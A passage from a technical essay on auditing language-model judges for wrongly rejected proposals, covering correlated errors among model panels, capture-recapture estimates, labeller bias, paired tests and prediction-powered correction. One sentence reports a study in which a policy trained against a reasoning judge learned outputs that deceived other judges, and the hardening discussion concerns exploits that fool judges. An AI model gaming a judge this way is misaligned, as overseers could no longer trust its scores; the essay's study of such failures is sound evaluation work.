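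Their hiring simulation is closer to the problem of rejected proposals. Each of 20 firms ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably poor fits, so the 20% is not an error rate. But it suggests that an applicant whom one model rejects often has little chance with the others.

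A panel of judges therefore contains fewer independent opinions than votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

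*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the same formula to newer models, which had to pick the better of two answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
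| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of the 400 pairs correctly, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each made only about 30 errors, so the correlation of 0.56 between their errors is uncertain, though still well above zero (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68).

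Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority verdict will be. In one test, they reversed the reference labels on items where judges with a strong bias towards one answer position had favoured the losing answer. The majority became less reliable, yet the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 because the errors were concentrated in part of the panel. An auditor who checked only the average correlation would have thought the panel had improved.

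Using a different kind of judge for the audit may not avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" from different vendors and found that both kinds tended to make the same mistakes. It mentions a reluctance to award the top grades as one possible cause, which would matter for outstanding proposals. Judges can also share errors in what they accept. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy trained against a reasoning judge produced outputs that also deceived other judges.

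All these measurements need reference answers, and nobody has a reliable set for unusual proposals, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. The reference answers also came from people or other models, so a mistake that a reference answer shares with the judges counts as correct.

### Why two auditors can agree and still miss the same items

Two auditors who search the same pile of rejects can estimate how many good items both have missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applied it to two lists of deaths. Translated to an audit,

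estimated total = (items the first auditor found × items the second found) / items both found.

If the second auditor found half of the first one's items, the formula assumes that she found half of all the good items in the pile.

In a hypothetical example, a judge has rejected 100 good proposals. Auditors can recognise 60 of them as good, but the other 40 look wrong to every auditor. The first auditor finds 40 of the recognisable proposals and the second, working independently, finds 30. They have 20 in common, so they estimate the total number of wrongly rejected proposals as 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Since they have found 50 different proposals, they conclude that they missed about ten, when they actually missed 50.

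*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four assumptions behind the method: the population stays the same between searches, records are matched correctly, the searches are independent, and every member has the same chance of being found. The arithmetic here is correct, but the last assumption is false because 40 of the 100 good proposals the judge rejected have no chance of being found. If the judge also accepted 200 good proposals, its actual false rejection rate is 100/300, or 33%, but the estimate of 60 rejected good proposals gives 60/260, or 23%.

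More auditors of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more convincing. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because the estimate is too low when two sources tend to record the same cases. But if a third auditor independently found 36 of the 60 recognisable proposals, including 24 that the first auditor found and 18 that the second found, both comparisons would again give an estimate of exactly 60.

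An auditor can't tell from the data alone how many items nobody can see. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that models that fit the observed overlaps equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It advises against giving any estimate unless there is a good reason to believe the assumption about the unseen items. An auditor with no such reason should report the 50 proposals found as a minimum.

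### Finding labellers who err differently

An auditor can recruit labellers from rival schools of thought to avoid repeating the errors of the experts who trained the judge. A panel on drug policy might include people who favour prohibition, people who favour legalisation, and doctors who treat addiction. This removes blind spots specific to one school, but not those that all the schools share.

The main drawback is that the auditor must decide what to do when the schools disagree. Suppose three schools each independently approve 60% of good unusual plans and 10% of bad ones. If one school's approval is enough, the vetted set includes 94% of the good plans but also 27% of the bad ones. If all three must approve, the set includes almost no bad plans but only 22% of the good ones. TASTE's agreement filter risks a milder version of this loss. The auditor can report the judge's rejection rate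 under both rules.

Some evidence suggests that people are more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. However, the calculation draws labels at random from a large group and scores them against that group's majority, so a mistake that most people make would count as the right answer. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a human panel would avoid a shared prejudice against novelty.

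Using labelling models from a different family costs little and removes the judge's preference for its own family, but most of the overlap in errors remains. In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, came from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9.

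In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading and small open models were almost uncorrelated (0.07), but combining the models did not make the panel more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small models chose the better answer only 66% of the time, and random guesses would also produce uncorrelated errors. Weaker models may therefore be more useful for flagging rejects that people should read than for voting on them.

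### Protecting the labels and informing the labellers

People tend to adopt a model's verdict once they have seen it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with a language model's suggested labels and others without. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the labels people chose after seeing suggestions as the answer key, the model's measured performance rose significantly.

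If labellers see the judge's score before they label an outcome, it could sway them and make some of the judge's false rejections look correct. Recording each label before the labeller sees the score prevents this and takes little more than careful organisation, but it can't remove an opinion that labellers already share with the judge.

Labellers can still benefit from seeing a model's opinion after making their own judgements. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled text by what it revealed about the speaker, showed annotators model outputs only at that stage. The outputs included some things people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark about food not looking vegetarian. An auditor who lets labellers revise their labels in this way should keep both the original and revised labels and calculate the false rejection rate with each. If models do any of the labelling, the auditor should also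 hide who wrote each item, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that stated authorship changed scores even when the text was identical.

Labels recorded early may still rest on a misunderstanding. An auditor can ask a proposal's supporters to explain why it is better than it looks, which helps when the judge and the labellers have missed the same fact or misread the same step. This doesn't help a good proposal that has no capable advocate, and it may not persuade people who understand the proposal but value different things.

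Advocacy can also win approval for bad proposals. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rejected proposals are good and that labellers overlooked all 20. If arguments persuade them to accept half of the good proposals and only 3% of the bad ones, they will accept ten good proposals and about 29 bad ones. The auditor therefore needs critics as well as advocates. The auditor also needs some proposals already known to be bad, to measure how often advocacy misleads labellers. This process can take hours per proposal, so it suits a small sample of rejects.

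### Outcomes and withheld items

When a rejected plan can be tried safely, its results can correct an error that every labeller made, which is the main advantage of outcomes over opinions. If 15 of 50 plans that everybody expected to fail turn out well, the auditor has found 15 errors that no vote would have revealed. But people still choose which plans to try and what to measure. If they measure only a bus network's running costs, they won't learn that it ended the isolation of elderly residents. Trials also take more money and time than the other remedies and carry a greater risk of harm.

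Withholding the test items from the judge's trainers stops a judge from passing just because it has learned the test, as chatbots may have learned XSTest. But it doesn't correct bad labels. If the experts who trained the judge also label the secret items, the judge and the audit will share those experts' blind spots.

If the test set is secret, outsiders can't check its labels, and developers still learn a little about it from every published result. The auditor could let a second organisation inspect the items in confidence, give developers only overall rates, and replace part of the set after each audit. New items need new labels, so the auditor would have to repeat the work of every other remedy for each new batch.

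### If no auditor stands outside present opinion

A critic could accept all these remedies and still doubt that an audit measures the right thing. "Good" means what people would approve of on reflection, and that reflection is unfinished. Rival schools developed in the same society, and proponents must appeal to what their listeners already believe. Even when an audit uses outcomes, people today decide which results matter. The audit would then compare the judge only with present opinion, and nobody in a real audit could know that the 40 overlooked proposals were good.

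The critic is right that an audit can't count errors that nobody can recognise. But auditors who have blind spots can still expose some of the judge's errors if those blind spots differ from the judge's.

In the example of the 100 rejected proposals, suppose a new auditor from another school joins the original two. She finds 24 good proposals, 12 among the 60 that the others can recognise and 12 among the 40 that they can't. If her search is otherwise independent of theirs, she has eight proposals in common with the first auditor and six with the second. Both comparisons give an estimate of 120, which is also wrong but is inconsistent with the earlier estimate of 60. Together, the three auditors have found 64 different proposals, which is more than the original estimate of the total.

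The first two auditors will probably reply that the 12 extra proposals are bad. They can then read the newcomer's reasons, check any disputed facts and label the proposals again. If they now accept nine of the 12, and the same procedure rarely leads them to accept proposals known to be bad, there is good reason to count their original labels for those nine as mistakes. Finding these mistakes doesn't require a final definition of "good". The auditors changed their minds after learning more, which is the kind of reflection the definition refers to. The other three proposals remain in dispute, and the auditor should report them separately.

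Researchers have also looked for views further from present opinion. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either GPT-5.5 or a model trained only on text from before 1930, and asked them to predict the moral judgements of the model they talked with. People who used the pre-1930 model reported more reflection and became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral.

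This doesn't make the older model a suitable labeller. Yakura and colleagues caution that it can't establish what people in 1930 believed, and it differs from GPT-5.5 in size and ability as well as in its training period. Opinion from 1930 is also no closer than today's opinion to what people would approve of on reflection. An auditor could use such a model to generate objections that a modern panel might not think of, then let the panel decide whether those objections have merit.

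Later generations may recognise some of the errors that everyone makes now, so an organisation can keep a sample of rejected proposals, along with the judge's scores and the labellers' reasons, and ask new people to label the proposals in ten years. The new labellers will have blind spots too, but probably not all the same ones.

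## A worked audit of one judge before and after hardening

In this invented example, an organisation uses a hardened judge to screen 10,000 proposals. The judge accepts 1,000 and rejects 9,000, and the organisation wants to know how many good proposals it is losing. An auditor draws 300 of the rejects and 200 of the acceptances at random, hides the judge's verdicts, and asks experts which proposals are good. The experts find 6 good proposals among the sampled rejects and 120 among the sampled acceptances.

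### From two samples to a false rejection rate

The auditor scales each sample up to the size of its pile:

| | Proposals | Sampled | Good in sample | Estimated good in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 180 |
| Accepted | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |

The false rejection rate is 180/(180 + 600), or about 23%. A judge that accepted one proposal in ten at random would reject 90% of the good ones, so this judge does far better than chance.

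The auditor needs both samples. If experts had found only 20 good proposals among the 200 acceptances, the judge would have accepted about 100 good proposals in total, and the same six good proposals found among the rejects would imply a false rejection rate of 64%.

Each good reject in the sample represents 30 in the pile, so finding a few more or fewer would change the result a lot. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 4.3% for 6 finds in 300. That corresponds to between 83 and 387 good rejects in the pile, and a false rejection rate between 12% and 39%. Also allowing for chance in the accepted sample moves the limits on the false rejection rate by less than a percentage point.

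Lawyers do the same calculation when they check whether a search has missed relevant documents. They usually report recall, the share of relevant documents found. Recall equals one minus the false rejection rate. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows that small samples can also overstate recall on average. In one example, the true recall was 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents from each pile averaged 31%. For a judge, this would make a false rejection rate of 75% look like 69%.

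A larger sample narrows the estimate, but slowly. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), legal reviewers became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the unread pile to within two percentage points. That margin is a worst case, and applied to the 2% in this audit it would allow a false rejection rate anywhere from 0% to 38%. If 2% of a sample that size were good, the interval would be roughly 18% to 28%, but the auditor would have to read eight times as many rejects.

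### Why a 1% labelling error matters so much

Suppose the experts wrongly call 1% of bad proposals good and make no other error. Almost all of the 300 sampled rejects are bad, so about three of the six that the experts called good are probably mistakes. Only about 80 of the sampled acceptances are bad, so the 120 that the experts called good should include less than one mistake on average.

The Rogan-Gladen formula, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives for estimating how common a disease is, corrects for such errors:

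true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of good proposals that experts call good, and specificity is the share of bad proposals that they call bad. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.99, the estimated share of good proposals among the rejects falls from 2% to (0.02 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 1%, which lowers the count from 180 to 91. The estimate for the accepted pile barely changes, from 600 to 596. The corrected false rejection rate is therefore 91/687, or about 13%. If the experts wrongly approved 2% of bad proposals, the corrected estimate of good proposals among the rejects would be zero.

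Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged views are mistakes. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured share. In this audit, the false positive rate is half the measured share.

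Overlooking good proposals distorts the rate only if experts overlook a different share of those the judge accepted than of those it rejected. If they recognise 80% of the good proposals it accepted but only 40% of the good ones it rejected, the true rate is about 38%.

The auditor also has to estimate how often the experts call bad proposals good. Suppose the auditor slips in 200 proposals already known to be bad, and the experts call two of them good. The 95% interval for this error rate is 0.3% to 3.6%, so the corrected false rejection rate could be from 0% to 21%, even before adding the sampling error.

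It would be more useful to have a second panel reread every proposal the first panel called good, which is only 126 more proposals to read. If each panel independently approved 1% of bad proposals, one bad proposal in 10,000 would pass both. In practice the rate will be higher, because some flawed proposals are plausible enough to fool both panels. The second panel needs to reread the proposals called good from both the accepted and rejected groups, or the two groups will be held to different standards.

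### Testing whether hardening increased false rejections

To measure how much hardening contributed, the auditor gives both versions of the judge the same vetted set of 100 good proposals:

| | Hardened judge accepts | Hardened judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original judge accepts** | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| **Original judge rejects** | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The number of rejections rose from 12 to 25. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the 19 proposals whose verdict changed. If hardening had no effect on the false rejection rate, each of these would be as likely to switch one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability that 19 tosses split at least as unevenly as 16 to 3, in either direction, is

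2 × (969 + 171 + 19 + 1)/2¹⁹ ≈ 0.004.

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact version too cautious and prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p value here is about 0.003, so the choice makes no practical difference.

Pairing helps because some proposals are difficult for any judge. If each version had judged a different 100 proposals, one version might have received more of the difficult ones. The 95% interval for the increase of 13 percentage points runs from 5 to 21 points with pairing, and would run from about 2 to 24 without it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" gain in precision, because it takes no extra test items.

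The hardened judge's 25% on the vetted set is close to the 23% estimated in use only by coincidence. Suppose 80 of the vetted proposals are familiar and 20 are unusual, and the hardened judge rejects 12 of the familiar ones (15%) and 13 of the unusual ones (65%). If 40% of the good proposals in use were unusual, it would reject 35% of the good proposals. The vetted proposals may also be easier to recognise as good. A vetted set is good for comparing two judges, but random samples from both piles are better for estimating how often a judge rejects good proposals in use.

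### Measuring the change on real proposals

The auditor can also measure the effect of hardening in actual use by running the original judge on the same 10,000 proposals. Experts need to read only the proposals on which the two versions disagree, because the others don't affect the difference between them.

Suppose the two judges disagree on 500 proposals. The hardened judge rejects 400 that the original accepted, including 110 good ones, and accepts 100 that the original rejected, including 20 good ones. The hardened judge therefore rejects 90 more good proposals than the original. With an estimated 780 good proposals in total, the false rejection rate rose by 11.5 percentage points. Across the interval for that total, 683 to 987, the rise is between 9 and 13 points.

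This comparison takes as much reading as the two original samples, but its result is much more precise. It is also less sensitive to labelling errors, because more than a quarter of the newly rejected proposals are good. If experts wrongly approved 1% of the bad ones, that would add only about three to the 110 counted as good.

### Reporting both error rates at the same threshold

On the same 500 proposals, the hardened judge also accepted 210 fewer bad proposals overall. It rejected 290 that it had accepted before hardening and accepted 80 that it had previously rejected.

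An organisation could also accept fewer bad proposals by raising the original judge's threshold. Suppose the auditor raises it until the original judge accepts as many bad proposals as the hardened one:

| | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, usual threshold | 90 | 610 | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Original judge, stricter threshold | 150 | 400 | 19.2% | 4.3% |
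| Hardened judge | 180 | 400 | 23.1% | 4.3% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad proposals that the judge accepts. Because a judge that accepts everything has no false rejections, the auditor should report both rates at the same threshold. Two-thirds of the extra false rejections can be attributed to greater strictness, because the original judge would have added about that many at the stricter threshold. The other 30 came from other effects of hardening.

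Raising the threshold looks better than hardening on these figures, but the 10,000 proposals may contain few of the attacks that hardening is meant to stop. The original judge could still give an exploit a score high enough to pass a stricter threshold. The auditor should therefore also measure the false acceptance rate on outputs from policies trained against each judge, using the same thresholds.

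### Splitting the estimate by novelty

The rate for unusual proposals could be much higher than the overall rate of 23%. Suppose an independent novelty metric puts 1,500 of the rejects and 100 of the acceptances in the highest band. A simple random sample of 300 rejects would include only about 50 highly novel ones, so the auditor samples 150 highly novel rejects and 150 others. From the acceptances, the auditor samples 50 highly novel proposals and 150 others.

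| | Highly novel | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects in pile | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Good among 150 sampled rejects | 8 | 2 |
| Estimated good rejects | 80 | 100 |
| Acceptances in pile | 100 | 900 |
| Good among sampled acceptances | 30 of 50 | 90 of 150 |
| Estimated good acceptances | 60 | 540 |
| False rejection rate | 57% | 16% |

The auditor combines the bands by adding the estimated numbers of good proposals instead of the raw finds. This again gives 180 good proposals rejected and 600 accepted.

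The 95% intervals are roughly 40% to 73% for highly novel proposals and 5% to 40% for the rest. The judge probably rejects good novel proposals more often than other good ones, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Sampling more novel proposals also makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, because it leaves fewer readings for the other rejects, which are much more numerous. An auditor who mainly wants the overall rate should sample fewer of the novel ones.

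### Sampling more heavily where good rejects are likely

The auditor can also find more good outcomes among the rejects by having a model independent of the judge flag those that might be good, then sampling the flagged ones more heavily. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if the auditor samples randomly within the flagged and unflagged groups and weights each group by its size, inaccurate flags make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

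Suppose a model flags 1,000 of the 9,000 rejects as possibly good. Experts read 150 flagged rejects and find 18 good ones, then read 150 unflagged rejects and find one. The estimate is 120 + 53 = 173 good rejects, for a false rejection rate of 22%. If the experts had found no good rejects in the unflagged sample, the rate would be 17%, and if they had found two, it would be 27%. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the unflagged group, which still needs a substantial sample because it contains the good proposals that the model missed.

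In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), using ten groups cut the spread of recall estimates by more than half compared with random sampling. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels by weighting by risk scores. But in a simulation, raising the scores to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few heavily weighted items dominated the estimate. An interval can also be misleadingly narrow when the sample misses rare errors with large weights. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* warns that the test set for Redwood's injury classifier may have missed a few such errors.

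A real audit shows how hard it is to find enough cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to scan records of AI agents at work for flaws in the tests. They calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed flaws to measure what share a scanner caught, but struggled to find that many even after oversampling the flagged records. One scanner caught an estimated 74% of tool failures, with a 95% interval of 42% to 100%. In the invented audit, finding 100 good outcomes among the rejects by random sampling would mean reading about 5,000 rejects.

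### What zero rejections can show

Even if the hardened judge accepts all 60 good proposals in a vetted set, its false rejection rate on such proposals could still be almost 5%. A judge with a 5% false rejection rate would accept all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the result only just excludes that rate at 95% confidence. With no rejections among *n* items, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items.

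The limit applies only to the kinds of proposals the auditor tested. If ten of the 60 were highly novel, the false rejection rate for such proposals could be as high as 26%.

Finding no good proposals among 60 sampled *rejects* is much weaker evidence. Up to about 5% of the rejects could still be good, which is 450 of the 9,000. With 600 good proposals accepted, the false rejection rate could be as high as 43%. The evidence is weaker still if labellers overlook good proposals. Mohl and colleagues calculate that keeping the upper limit at 5% takes about 75 sampled rejects if labellers catch 80% of good proposals, and about 120 if they catch half.

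### Adding labels from a language model

Expert time limits all these estimates, but a language model can label every reject. Several recent methods use a few human labels to correct many model labels. Suppose a model labels 900 of the 9,000 rejects as good (10%). Of the 300 that experts read, it labels 36 as good (12%), including five of the six that the experts judged good.

The simplest version of prediction-powered inference subtracts the model's average error on the human-labelled items from its overall estimate. On those items, the model overstated the share of good proposals by 12% − 2% = 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 10% − 10% = 0%. It fell to zero because the labelled sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of proposals that the model liked than the full set did.

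A tuned version gives the model less weight:

estimate = human share + λ × (model's share overall − model's share in the sample).

The auditor chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.135, so the estimate is 2% + 0.135 × (10% − 12%), or 1.7%. That gives 156 good rejects and a false rejection rate of 21%. The tuned version reduces the standard error by only about 5%, while the simple version more than doubles it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) makes the general point that prediction-powered inference corrects bias but may not improve precision when the model's labels are only weakly related to the truth.

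*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the items. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the simple one, and 76 to 96 with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

These results assume the auditor chooses the human-labelled items at random from the same pile. An auditor who oversamples some groups has to add weights, and one who uses early results to decide what to label next needs a method designed for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume a fixed sampling plan.

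*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) favours the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the share of good items differs between the human-labelled set and actual use. The correction does assume that the model's error rate on good items is the same in both settings, and likewise its error rate on bad items. Even so, none of the seven models tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for corrected model labels to beat using the same number of human labels directly.

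Hardening could easily break that assumption, because the newly rejected proposals may include exploits that also fool the labelling model. Suppose the model recognises 80% of good proposals and wrongly approves 5% of the bad proposals the original judge rejected, but 8% of those the hardened judge rejected. An auditor who used the old 5% to correct the new labels would estimate that the hardened judge rejected 533 good proposals, a false rejection rate of 47%, when the true figures are 180 and 23%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using the same correction for two models reversed the apparent direction of the difference between them. The auditor should therefore collect separate human labels for each judge's rejects.

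Other methods add different assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model's error rates to a range estimated from the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when the error rates were estimated separately for different levels of model confidence, but it introduces bias if the true error rates lie outside the range. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) estimates the true positive rate directly. If "positive" means good, the false rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate. The paper's basic method assumes that every proposal is equally likely to get a human label. In this audit, experts read 20% of the acceptances but only 3% of the rejections, so the auditor would need one of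 the paper's versions for unequal sampling rates.

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. If the experts wrongly approve 1% of bad proposals, those errors also affect the tuned estimate, and correcting for them lowers the estimated false rejection rate from 21% to about 10%.
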